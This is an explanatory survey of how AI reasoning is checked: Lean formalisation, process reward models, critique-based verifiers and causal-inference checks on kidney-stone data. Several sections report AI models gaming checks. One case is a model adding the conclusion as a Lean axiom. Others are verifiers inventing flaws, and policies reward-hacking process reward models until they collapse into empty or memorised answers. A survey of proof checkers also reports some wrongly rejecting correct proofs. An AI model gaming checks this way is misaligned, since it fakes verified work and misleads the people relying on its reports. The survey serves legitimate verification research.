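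Traces that pass the check are more likely to have the right answer, but how much more depends on the subject. On logic puzzles, 94.1% of the traces that passed had the right answer, compared with 75.8% of all traces. On biomedical questions, the figures were 84.3% and 81.4%. When Feng and colleagues let the model revise its trace after seeing the errors, the pass rate on the puzzles rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, but overall accuracy fell slightly, to 74.1%.

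NSF-CoT gives each step three scores. A step is grounded if the full text supports it, valid if the facts the model relied on support it, and useful if it helps to reach the answer. Pramanik and colleagues estimate which facts the model relied on using counterfactual attribution, which tests how the output would change if a fact were different. Suppose the document supports the step "Charlie qualifies", but the model would have written it whatever the age limit was. The step is grounded but not valid in this sense, because the model did not rely on the age limit.

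PRoSFI avoids much of the translation because its problems come with formal versions of their premises. The model writes each step as a structured record with a number, the earlier steps it uses, a logical rule and a formal conclusion, which a prover then checks. The reward is 1 if the answer is right and every step passes, but only 0.3 if the answer is right and any step fails. Chen and colleagues trained a small model this way and compared it with one rewarded only for right answers. Both got over 91% of hard logic problems right, but the second model's reasoning was valid in only 22.0% of cases. A language model judged validity, so this figure is an estimate. The prover could not replace that judge because the formal records may leave out part of the written reasoning.

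### When the translation does the cheating

Suppose that a model cannot show that Charlie qualifies. It could write this instead:

```
axiom shortcut : Qualifies charlie
theorem goal : Qualifies charlie := shortcut
```

Lean accepts the proof because one of the axioms is the conclusion itself. In pure mathematics, the command `#print axioms` would reveal this, since most theorems need only the three standard axioms. In an everyday argument, every premise is an axiom, so the added one would be listed among legitimate ones and be harder to spot.

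Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested whether models do this. They gave 303 logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. For each problem, the model had to decide whether a conclusion was true, false or uncertain given some premises. In one design, the model wrote the axioms, the theorem and the proof in a single pass, and 87% to 99% of this code compiled.

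Kim and colleagues also tried to get the models to cheat by telling them which answer to prove. They ran each problem twice, once for "true" and once for "false", and in some runs added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. A model that could not prove the required answer usually reported failure. A few problems got proofs in both directions, but many of these problems were faulty. In four of them, the premises stated both that James works in the lab and that he does not. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a faithful translation allowed both proofs.

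Kim and colleagues therefore found no systematic gaming in the single-pass design. They count a translation error as gaming if it makes possible a proof that a faithful translation would not allow, whether or not the model intended it.

A two-stage design did worse. The model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, and then had to add a proof without changing them. GPT-5 often added axioms anyway, mostly on problems where its first attempts at a proof had failed. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues analysed, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. In 17 it was general knowledge, and in 12 it contradicted the existing axioms. This cheating is easy to catch by comparing the code from the two stages, and a program could prevent it by pasting the model's proof into the original file.

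DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever changed the axioms, but it sometimes mistranslated premises in the first stage, so comparing the two stages showed nothing wrong. One problem states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and asks whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. Connecting the two requires a rule that whoever wins the most medals in a place wins the most at the event held there. GPT-5 kept the place and the event separate, could not prove the conclusion and added it as an axiom. It then answered "uncertain", apparently because it detected that the axiom was illegitimate. DeepSeek-R1 translated "in Tokyo" as "at the last Olympics", although it had written in its trace that this would make the theorem trivial, and correctly answered "true". Many people would read the sentence the same way, so it is not always clear whether a model has interpreted a premise or mistranslated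 it.

The language model that judged the translations missed this case and another in which DeepSeek-R1 had turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores. When Kim and colleagues checked 50 of the judging model's verdicts by hand, they found six overlooked errors and some false alarms. Their finding about gaming therefore covers only the kinds of error their tests could detect.

A model can also translate the same English sentence into different logic from one run to the next. In one run, a model translated "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" as a claim about at least one person, and in another as a claim about everyone. Lean can check a proof from either version, but the two versions may support different conclusions.

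### A wrong argument with a correct Lean proof

Even if the formal theorem is a faithful translation, its Lean proof may differ from the written argument. Bastounis and colleagues give an example using the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. A user gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of this fact and asked it to write the argument in Lean. According to the proof, the polynomial equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², and neither factor is negative. But at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model returned a valid Lean proof that used this factorisation instead.

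The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but the user's argument is still wrong. A faithful translation of an invalid step will not compile, so a model asked to revise its code until Lean accepts it has to repair or replace the argument. In another example, the model replaced a correct argument.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in a far more important result. OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up, or stop being smooth, in finite time. It released a paper along with Lean code that it said formalised "the results presented in" the paper.

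One of these results is a lemma that limits how sharply a certain function can vary. The paper bounds the function's first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest theorem in the Lean code needs *m* + 5 and is therefore weaker. The paper also bounds a term involving pressure, where the code proves a different bound by a different method.

Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true, and they do not claim that the paper's proof is wrong. Any weaker lemma in the Lean proof was evidently strong enough to prove the theorem. But a mathematician who wants to use the paper's stronger lemma elsewhere cannot cite the Lean code as a check of it, so experts need to review the written proof as they would any other. OpenAI's description of the code is ambiguous on this point, since "results" could mean the main theorems or every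 lemma.

Translating a whole text is harder still, because every definition and statement has to be right. In spring 2026, Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 45,000 Lean declarations. The project reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, looked through the translated books and could not find one without a fatal error. The project had checked its translations for faithfulness, but mostly with other AI models.

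### What no translator can do

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their example is a textbook that defines *n* as the smallest natural number for which a certain polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers. The book then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. This identity is true of every number, but if the equation has a solution for every natural number, neither *n* nor *r* exists. They require a faithful translator to detect this and not translate the remark.

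No program can always tell whether *n* exists. Earlier work showed that for any computer program, there is a polynomial equation with nine unknowns that has a solution exactly when the program stops on input *n*. Deciding whether there is an *n* for which the equation has no solution therefore means deciding whether the program has any input on which it never stops.

The question about *n* is harder than the halting problem, which asks whether a program stops on a given input. Turing showed that no program can solve the halting problem in every case. Even a machine that could solve it in every case would be unable to answer the question about *n*. Bastounis and colleagues add more layers to the definition to construct questions at every level of a standard hierarchy of difficulty.

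A model can accidentally write Lean code that avoids the question. Lean's function for finding the smallest number in a set returns 0 if the set is empty. Code that uses it therefore gives *r* the value 1 when *r* should not exist, and the identity then compiles.

The theorem rules out a translator that always gives a definite answer and is never wrong, whatever the text. It allows one that is right about nearly everything people write, or one that sometimes answers "I don't know". A translator could also state the existence of *n* as a separate claim and leave the proof to someone else. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often models mistranslate ordinary arguments.

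### Catching mistranslations

One way to test a translation is to translate it back. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett had models translate rules from the Texas transportation and wildlife codes into logical formulas, put the formulas back into English, and formalise the English again. A formal tool then checked whether the two formulas were logically equivalent. They would not be equivalent if, for example, "under 21" had become "21 or under". When the formulas disagreed, the system tried to work out which translation was wrong and repair only that one. Rules that failed the check showed 1.4 to 2.5 times more drift in meaning than rules that passed.

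The check can miss an error in the first translation. If a model formalises "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the next two translations, into English and back into logic, are accurate, the formulas will agree. Somebody still has to compare the English translation with the original. Bastounis and colleagues object that the translation into English may also be unfaithful, so this comparison raises the same problem. They are right that the comparison cannot guarantee a faithful translation, but it can still expose many unfaithful ones.

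Checking steps separately helps with arguments like the wrong proof about the polynomial. If a proof goes from a to b and then from b to c, a prover that gets from a to c by its own route has not tested either step. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) splits a proof into small steps, picks out the suspicious ones, and formalises each as a separate claim. In the polynomial proof, one such claim would be that x³ − x² − x + 1 equals (x − 1)(x + 1)². Setting x = 0 shows that this is false.

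FaithSieve uses Lean's verdict only if the formal claim is close enough in meaning to the original. A language model scores the match between the premises, the match between the conclusions, and the overall match, each from 0 to 1. The final score is the square root of the product of the first two scores, multiplied by the third. For example, if the premises match perfectly (1) but the conclusion has changed (0.25), an overall match of 0.8 gives a final score of 0.4.

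On 350 olympiad-style problems, FaithSieve with GPT-5.4 identified the first wrong step, or correctly found none, in 81.4% of proofs. GPT-5.4 did so in 72.3% when it judged the proofs directly. On 200 university-level problems, the figures were 84.5% and 75.0%.

Other checks do not rely on a language model's judgment. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, test a formal equation by calculating both sides at sample points. This catches a wrong sign, but it can miss an equation that fails only at a few isolated points. They also test for vacuity by replacing a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, probably because the premises contradict each other. They added this test after a model approved a theorem whose premises could not all be true. The test would also expose the contradictory premises about James.

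Mei and Douglas combined these tests with a language model's review, which included comparing the original with an English back-translation. They accepted a statement only if no test found a problem with it. The table compares this method with GPT-5.5 judging alone.

| Test set | Wrong statements among those accepted: combined / GPT-5.5 alone | Correct statements flagged: combined / GPT-5.5 alone |
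|---|---|---|
| Special functions | 4.8% / 15.7% | 45.1% / 17.6% |
| Graduate mathematics | 1.9% / 4.4% | 38.4% / 11.4% |
| Undergraduate mathematics | 9.2% / 14.8% | 14.7% / 8.0% |

The combined method accepted fewer wrong statements on every set, but it also flagged many more correct ones, which a person then has to review. Mei and Douglas chose this trade-off because other proofs may build on a wrong statement once it is in a library. The rates would differ elsewhere, since they deliberately corrupted some of the statements in the special-functions set. Reviewing the flags can be worth the effort even for established work. Expert reviewers confirmed 205 defects in a collection of 617 statements from research-level formalisation projects.

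## How well can AI models judge one another's reasoning steps?

Few reasoning traces reach a proof checker, because someone would have to formalise them first. More often, developers have a second language model judge the trace. That model can accept an invalid step or chain (a false acceptance) or reject a valid one (a false rejection). Neither error rate means much without the other, because a model that rejects everything never makes a false acceptance.

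### Scoring answers and scoring steps

An **outcome reward model** gives a whole solution one score, which estimates how likely the final answer is to be right, while a **process reward model** scores every step. The bulb trace "24 × 6 = 134, so 48 are faulty, so 96 work" ends in the right answer, so an outcome reward model should score it highly. A process reward model should give the first step a low score, which shows where the mistake is. Developers use both kinds to pick the best of several answers, steer a search towards promising partial solutions, and supply the reward when training another model.

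In 2022 Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared rewarding a model for its final answer with rewarding it for each reasoning step, using school word problems and steps marked by people. Both approaches produced about the same number of right answers, but good reasoning required feedback on the steps or a reward model that imitated such feedback. Among the right answers from their best system, 3.4% had faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% for the best earlier system. A year later Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human labels on steps in solutions to competition problems. They had a model write 1,860 solutions to each test problem and let a reward model choose one. The process reward model chose a right answer for 78.2% of the problems and the outcome reward model for 72.4%, while choosing the most common answer was right for 69.6%.

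A process reward model reads the problem and the steps so far, and gives a probability that the latest step is right. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) uses labels that mark only the first wrong step, because it is unclear what "right" means for a step built on a mistake. Suppose a person marks step 3 as the first wrong step. If the model gives the first three steps probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 of being right, it gives the person's label a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.3), or about 0.50. Training adjusts the model to raise this probability across all the labelled solutions.

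### Labels from finished solutions

Human labels are expensive, so many developers estimate them without anyone having to read the steps. They cut a solution off after a given step, have a model finish it many times, and count how often the model reaches the known answer.

Suppose a model finishes the bulb trace 16 times from the wrong step "24 × 6 = 134". In 12 of the attempts it corrects the error, or uses 144 without comment, and reaches the right answer, 96. The wrong step gets a label of 12/16 = 0.75. Some methods check only whether any attempt succeeds, and they would label the step fully correct. A valid first step in a much harder problem, from which the same model reaches the answer in 2 of 16 attempts, gets a label of only 0.125. The label measures how likely this particular model is to reach the answer from a given step, which depends on how well it recovers from mistakes and how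 hard the rest of the problem is.

Results on ProcessBench suggest that this matters in practice. This 2024 benchmark consists of model-written solutions to mathematics problems, in which people marked the first wrong step, if there was one. The score is the harmonic mean 2ab/(a + b), where a is the checker's accuracy on flawed solutions and b its accuracy on correct ones, so a checker that passes everything scores 0. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, list scores for two checkers, both built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On school word problems, the one trained on human labels scored 68.2 and the one trained on estimated labels 62.5. On olympiad-level problems, the scores were 44.3 and 7.7. The two training sets also contain different solutions, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. Later methods filter out some of the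 noise in estimated labels or combine those labels with a stronger model's judgments, and they do much better.

### Turning step scores into one score

To compare whole solutions, a developer has to combine the step scores, for example by multiplying them or taking the lowest. If a five-step chain has scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9, the product is 0.26 and the lowest score is 0.4. The product is the probability that the whole chain is right if each score is the probability that a step is right given that the earlier ones are.

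The product penalises length. Thirty steps at 0.95 each have a product of 0.21, lower than the short chain with an obvious weak point, while their minimum is 0.95. The minimum ignores how many doubtful steps there are. A third option is to use only the last step's score, 0.9 in the short chain, which assumes the model took the earlier steps into account. Gadetsky and colleagues found that choosing between the last score and the product made little difference when picking the best of eight answers. Average accuracy differed by at most one percentage point for each of the four answering models they tested.

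### Checkers that write a critique

Newer checkers are ordinary language models that write an analysis before they judge, which gives readers reasons that a bare score does not. Writing the analysis also improves the judgment. In one problem from Fan and colleagues, the task is to compute 0 raised to an enormous power. The candidate solution answers 1, citing the rule that a positive number to the power 0 is 1. A small model, Qwen3-4B, wrote in its analysis that the solution had the rule backwards. This model scored 63.8 on ProcessBench when it wrote an analysis first and 47.5 when it had to give its labels immediately.

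A model can also invent the flaws it reports. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran into this in *DeepSeekMath-V2* when they trained a verifier of whole proofs. Experts gave each training proof 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. The verifier listed the problems it found and predicted the score, and its reward was 1 minus the distance between its prediction and the experts' score. The reward did not depend on the list, so a verifier that correctly gave a flawed proof 0 earned the full reward even if the problems it listed did not exist.

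Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model to check whether the verifier's criticisms were real and justified its score. The verifier's reward became its mark for scoring accuracy multiplied by the second model's mark for its critique. If the verifier gives 0.5 to a proof that deserves 0, its accuracy mark is 0.5, and if the second model also rates its critique at 0.5, the reward is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average quality of the critiques, as rated by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the scores. A human assessment of the critiques would be stronger evidence.

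*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents OSVerify, a checker that also separates proposing errors from confirming them, on the idea that confirming a particular error is easier than finding one. The first stage reads the solution as a whole, then in halves and quarters, and proposes as many errors as it can. The second takes each proposed error separately and judges 16 times whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the solution. The solution's rejection score is the highest share of yes votes that any proposed error receives. If three proposed errors get 1, 2 and 14 yes votes, the score is 14/16, or about 0.88.

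Nie and colleagues wanted to save experts' time without losing valid solutions, so they compared checkers at the same rate of false rejections. The table shows the share of invalid solutions each method rejected when that rate was held to at most 5%. All three methods used gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak model, to imitate problems that are too hard for the checker to solve.

| Method | University competition problems | Research problems |
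|---|---|---|
| 16 votes on the whole solution | 38.4% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify with extra training for the second stage | 89.6% | 62.3% |

The cut-off for rejection was set using the test solutions themselves, so results on new material would probably be somewhat worse. The second stage also helps other checkers, such as the one in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which rewrites a proof into modules and checks them one by one. When no valid solution could be rejected, simple voting with this checker caught none of the invalid solutions, while adding the second stage caught 92.6% of them.

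With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it, and experts confirmed that the mistakes were real. The main conclusions still held after the corrections. OpenAI's own models had already reviewed the work before OSVerify checked it.

### Training checkers without step labels

Two methods from 2026 do not need labelled steps. TIPS, which Fan and colleagues published in September, needs only solutions whose final answers are known to be right or wrong. The checker writes an analysis, labels each step, and gives a verdict on the answer. Its reward is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise, whatever it wrote about the steps. The checker assesses each solution several times, and training reinforces everything in the higher-scoring attempts, including the analysis and the step labels.

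This should improve the step labels if checking the steps is the best way to reach the verdict. Fan and colleagues make the argument precise with an inequality:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information that the written analysis (Z) gives about which steps are correct (Y), beyond what the network had worked out before writing (R). On the right, H(D | R) is the uncertainty before writing about whether the answer is right (D), and H_b(P_e) is the uncertainty that corresponds to the verdict's error rate. The last term is the uncertainty about the answer that would remain for someone who knew exactly which steps were correct. If the network starts out undecided (1 bit), its verdicts are wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and the last term is 0.1 bits, then the analysis must carry at least 0.43 bits about the steps. That information could be only that there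 is a mistake somewhere, so the inequality does not guarantee that the checker finds the step containing the mistake.

The experiments are more convincing. A 4-billion-parameter model rose from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench after training on just 3,200 solutions. Without special training, GPT-5.4 scored 79.4 and o1-mini 87.9. But another small model's verdicts kept improving while its step labels peaked early and then got worse, apparently because it had learned a shortcut to the verdict. Gains were also smaller when models judged the work of software agents, with the 4-billion-parameter model improving by 5.4 points. An agent often fails because it left something out, and then there may be no invalid step to find.

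Gadetsky and colleagues' method, from May, does not even need known answers. It uses the probabilities that an ordinary language model gives to a plus or minus sign after each step. Suppose the probabilities of a plus sign after the three steps of the bulb trace are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. "No error" then has a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.22, while "the first step is wrong" has a probability of 0.7. The process reward model learns to pick the more likely option. Scoring about 13 solutions together made the judgments more reliable, but the language model then tended to give every solution the same label. So Gadetsky and colleagues added a penalty for batches in which nearly all the labels were "no error" or "first step".

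On the hardest part of ProcessBench, the resulting checker located 34% of first errors and passed only 48% of correct solutions, compared with 19% and 44% for the language model it learned from. When choosing the best of eight answers, it was right on 60.1% of problems, while a matching checker trained on human labels was right on 60.0%. The highest possible score was 69.1%, because the remaining problems had no right answer among the eight. A checker can evidently be poor at locating errors and still rank answers as well as another, so these rankings are not a reliable guide to whether a particular step is valid.

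### How often models miss an error

Most ProcessBench problems have a short final answer, so a checker that knows the answer can guess whether the solution is flawed. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from 200 solutions by leading models to recent olympiad-level problems, most of them open-ended. Experts spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps. A process reward model that had scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench scored 37.3 on Hard2Verify. GPT-5 did best, with 69.7. Llama 3.3 scored only 2.5, although its accuracy on flawed and correct solutions averaged 49.4%. These two figures imply that it judged nearly 98% of one group correctly and about 1% of the other. Pandit and colleagues explain that weak checkers mark almost every step as correct.

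*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 888 proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. The models had to judge whole proofs and explain their verdicts. A language model then compared the explanations with experts' notes. The last column gives the score on invalid proofs when the explanation also had to match those notes.

| Checker | False rejections | False acceptances | Invalid proofs: score when the explanation counts |
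|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21.1% | 26.7% | 55.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 29.4% | 55.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.5% | 33.1% | 51.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 51.0% | 39.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 62.1% | 35.0 |

Checkers can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but its score fell to 55.1 when its explanations were also graded. Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs on which an AI checker wavered, so error rates on ordinary proofs should be lower.

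Nearly all of GPT-5.5's false rejections came from being too strict, such as treating a conventional omission as an error. Two thirds of its false acceptances involved faulty reasoning, and most of the rest involved incomplete arguments or wrong references to earlier steps. When GPT-5.5 wrote its own proofs, its failures more often came from choosing the wrong approach, so a model may overlook errors in others' proofs that it seldom makes in its own.

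Repeating the check helps less than one might expect. Kong and colleagues trained their own checker and accepted a proof only if it passed all eight checks. On 94 proofs kept out of training, false acceptances fell from 23.0% to 15.0%, while false rejections rose from 18.6% to 20.6%. If the eight checks had been independent, only about one invalid proof in 128,000 would have passed them all, so the checker evidently tends to miss the same errors each time.

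Stronger models have come out since, but they also miss errors. Nie and colleagues report that 12 rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro failed to catch a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years. The human reviewers also missed it, but OSVerify found it.

Human judgment is an imperfect standard even for school-level olympiads. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 US olympiad. Two experts marked the solutions out of 7, giving the same mark in 58% of cases and marks within one point of each other in 85%. Their agreement was 0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect and large disagreements count more heavily. None of the 20 models tested agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with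 each other.

Some models reject correct reasoning instead of accepting too much. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models check proofs in a simple formal notation. DeepSeek-V3 rejected all 247 correct proofs, and GPT-5.2 rejected 12% of them. Another DeepSeek model accepted 28 of the 53 faulty proofs. Error rates on one kind of proof are therefore poor predictors of error rates on another.

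### Training against a learned checker

Critics object that a checker with good test results may still be unsuitable for training other models. The errors in a test come from models that were not trained to score highly with that checker. Training a model on the checker's scores pushes it towards whatever the checker rates highly, including any kind of text the checker overrates.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small model on problems from a US mathematics competition, with a process reward model as the only source of reward. The reward climbed above 0.9 out of 1, while fewer than 4% of the answers were right. The model was too weak to solve many of these problems anyway, so the result shows that the reward rose without a matching gain in ability, not that training made the model worse. Tiwari and colleagues attribute about 43% of the rise to style.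 One process reward model gave high scores to elaborate but flawed working, and another to solutions with so little content that they had hardly any errors.

In *PAPO* (2026), a larger model trained the same way did collapse, solving 2.4% of a set of olympiad problems after 1,000 rounds. When it got stuck, it switched to memorised text that scored well but confidently answered a different question. Gadetsky and colleagues saw a model start giving empty answers after about 30 rounds because their process reward model, trained on human labels, rated such answers highly.

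Researchers have tried several remedies:

- **Using the weakest step.** If the reward depends on roughly the minimum step score, a model cannot make up for a bad step by adding many safe ones. This delays the collapse but does not always prevent it, since Gadetsky and colleagues' model with the empty answers was already training this way.
- **Mixing in known answers.** *PAPO* combines step scores with a reward for the right answer. Gadetsky and colleagues did this for 10% of their problems, but some of their runs still collapsed.
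- **Changing how the checker learns.** *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) trains the checker on pairs of correct and plausible but wrong steps, so that it learns to rank the correct one higher. Gadetsky and colleagues' label-free checker held up better than its twin trained on human labels. Two models trained on its scores alone to the end with no sign of collapse, and one of them reached 82.9% on a standard test, against 80.1% with rewards for right answers. A third model did collapse, though later than with the twin.
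- **Retraining the checker.** As DeepSeek's prover improved, Shao and colleagues kept training the verifier on its new proofs. They ran many checks on each proof and had the second model confirm any reported errors. In the last two rounds this process supplied all the labels, with no human marking.

DeepSeek's results are the best evidence that training against a learned checker can produce a good prover. People marked the final proofs, so the prover could not have succeeded merely by satisfying its verifier. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. The system also used a lot of computation on these contests, generating and refining many proofs until one passed all 64 checks or it ran out of rounds. However, competition problems are known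 to have solutions, and experts can mark the proofs in a reasonable time. Where neither is true, it is much harder to notice that a model has learned to satisfy its checker instead of solving the problem.

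## How can a causal inference be checked?

A proof checker or language model that judges reasoning tests whether each step follows from the ones before. A causal inference also needs a premise about how the world works, which observational data cannot confirm. As *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) explains, records of symptoms and diseases show how often the two occur together, but not whether curing the symptom would cure the disease.

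Pearl uses separate notation for seeing and doing. Seeing is written P(y | x), the probability of outcome y among people who happened to get x. Doing is written P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if somebody gave x to everyone. The two can differ when there is a **confounder**, a common cause of x and y. The carrier who handled boxes roughly and carried the cheapest bulbs was a source of confounding.

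### The kidney-stone data

*Simpson's Paradox in Clinical Research* (Bonovas and Piovani, 2023) reproduces the results of two treatments for kidney stones in 700 patients. Treatment A is open surgery, and treatment B removes the stone through a small puncture in the back.

| Stones | Cured with A | Cured with B |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
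| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Treatment A had a higher success rate than treatment B for both small and large kidney stones, yet B had the higher rate overall. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurred because doctors gave A to 77% of patients with large stones, which are harder to cure, but to only 24% of patients with small stones.

To estimate what would happen if everyone got the same treatment, an analyst weights the cure rates by the share of each stone size among all 700 patients. Small stones make up 51% and large ones 49%:

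- A: 0.51 × 93.1% + 0.49 × 73.0% = 83.3%
- B: 0.51 × 86.7% + 0.49 × 68.8% = 77.9%

*Causal Confirmation Measures* uses the same weights and also favours A. Anyone who doubts this conclusion can inspect the causal graph, the derivation showing that the data are enough to compute the effect, the estimate, and the tests meant to refute it.

### The graph

In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may directly affect the second. The kidney-stone graph has arrows from stone size to treatment, from stone size to cure, and from treatment to cure. Pearl points out that the assumptions are in the missing arrows, because a missing arrow rules out a direct effect, while an arrow allows an effect of any strength, including zero.

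In this graph, only size has arrows to both treatment and cure, so using the graph means assuming that size is the only confounder. If surgeons also tended to give frail patients treatment B, and frailty lowers the chance of a cure, that assumption is false. Readers could not detect the mistake from the table, because a graph with arrows between all three pairs of variables is compatible with any figures.

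Graphs with more missing arrows can conflict with data. Suppose the hospital also recorded the length of its surgical waiting list, and the graph's only arrow from the waiting list goes to treatment. Among patients with the same stone size and treatment, the cure rate should then be the same whether the list was long or short. A program can find every such prediction by applying a criterion called d-separation to the paths between variables. If the prediction fails, something in the graph is wrong, but frailty might be a confounder or long waits might harm patients. As Pearl explains, data can test a graph's assumptions together but not one by one.

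### The derivation

An effect is **identifiable** if all causal models that fit the graph and produce the same observable data also give the same effect. One way to show this is to rewrite P(y | do(x)) as an expression without "do". *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the three rules of Pearl's do-calculus for doing so. One rule adds or removes an observation, another exchanges an intervention for an observation, and the third adds or removes an intervention. Each rule applies only if certain variables are independent in the graph after some of its arrows are deleted.

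With t for treatment, s for stone size and y for cure, the derivation takes three steps:

1. P(y | do(t)) = Σₛ P(y | do(t), s) × P(s | do(t)). This is ordinary probability, splitting the patients by size.
2. P(s | do(t)) = P(s). Choosing a treatment does not change how big the stone was, so the rule for removing an intervention applies.
3. P(y | do(t), s) = P(y | t, s). Among patients with stones of the same size, those who got a treatment are a fair guide to what it would do for the rest, so the exchange rule applies.

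Together these give the adjustment formula, Σₛ P(y | t, s) × P(s), which is the weighted average above. To check the third step, a program deletes the arrow from treatment to cure and confirms that no connection between the two remains when size is held fixed. If the graph also had frailty as an unrecorded common cause, a connection would remain and the step would fail, as would any other derivation. Known algorithms find a derivation whenever one exists and otherwise report that the effect is not identifiable.

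Analysts often use a shortcut called the back-door criterion. According to lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, it allows adjusting for a set of variables if none of them is an effect of the treatment and if together they block every path between treatment and outcome that begins with an arrow into the treatment. The first condition matters because adjusting for more variables is not always safer. For example, adjusting for complications after surgery could hide part of the surgery's effect. Adjusting for a common effect of two variables can even create a false association between them. In Pearl's example, two coin tosses are independent, but once somebody reveals that at least one landed tails, a head on the first means a tail on the second.

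A program can therefore check the adjustment formula given the graph. It cannot check that size is the only confounder.

### The estimate

Anyone can redo the arithmetic, but the estimate is still uncertain because the 700 patients are a sample. Treatment A's adjusted advantage is 5.4 percentage points, with a standard 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 12. Even if the graph is right, the data are compatible with no advantage. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 80 patients who had treatment B for large stones.

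### Tests meant to refute the result

A **placebo test** replaces the real treatment with a fake one, for example by shuffling the treatment labels among patients at random, and repeats the analysis. The estimated effect should be close to zero. If it is not, the code or the statistical method is producing effects that do not exist. The test cannot reveal confounding, because shuffling also breaks the link between treatment and stone size. The unadjusted comparison that favours B would pass, because about 80% of patients would be cured in both shuffled groups.

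A **negative control** is usually an outcome that the treatment cannot have affected but a suspected confounder could have. One possible example is the number of hospital stays in the year before the operation. If A's patients had fewer earlier stays than B's patients with stones of the same size, they were probably healthier to begin with. Such a difference can reveal a confounder that nobody recorded. Finding no difference is less informative, because it is evidence only against confounders that also affect the negative control. If the best surgeons mostly performed A, for example, their patients' earlier hospital stays would not reveal this.

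**Sensitivity analysis** calculates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. For example, Cornfield's inequality shows that a confounder can reverse the association between a treatment and an outcome only if the confounder is more strongly associated with the outcome than the treatment is. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* applies this to data comparing kidney-stone treatments. Doctors cured 88% of small stones and 72% of large ones, a gap of 16 points, while the overall gap between the treatments was only about 5 points, so stone size met this condition for reversing the comparison.

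The same kind of calculation works for an unmeasured confounder. Suppose some trait raises the chance of a cure by 20 percentage points under either treatment. The trait would have to be about 27 points more common among A's patients than among B's patients with stones of the same size to account for all of A's adjusted advantage. Adjusting for size moved the comparison by 10 points, so a second confounder with a little over half that influence would be enough. Doctors may have a view on whether such a trait is likely, but the calculation cannot establish whether it exists.

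### How language models do on causal questions

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023) introduced the Corr2Cause benchmark, which has more than 200,000 questions about whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations. The claim usually does not follow, but it can. For example, if A and C are unrelated and each correlates with B, then A and C must both cause B, provided there are no hidden variables and no effects that cancel out.

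Early models did poorly on these questions. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, improved the results of five models by leading them through the PC algorithm one question at a time. The algorithm links every pair of variables, removes the links that the independences rule out, and then works out the direction of the remaining links. Asking one question at a time also produces intermediate answers that a person can check.

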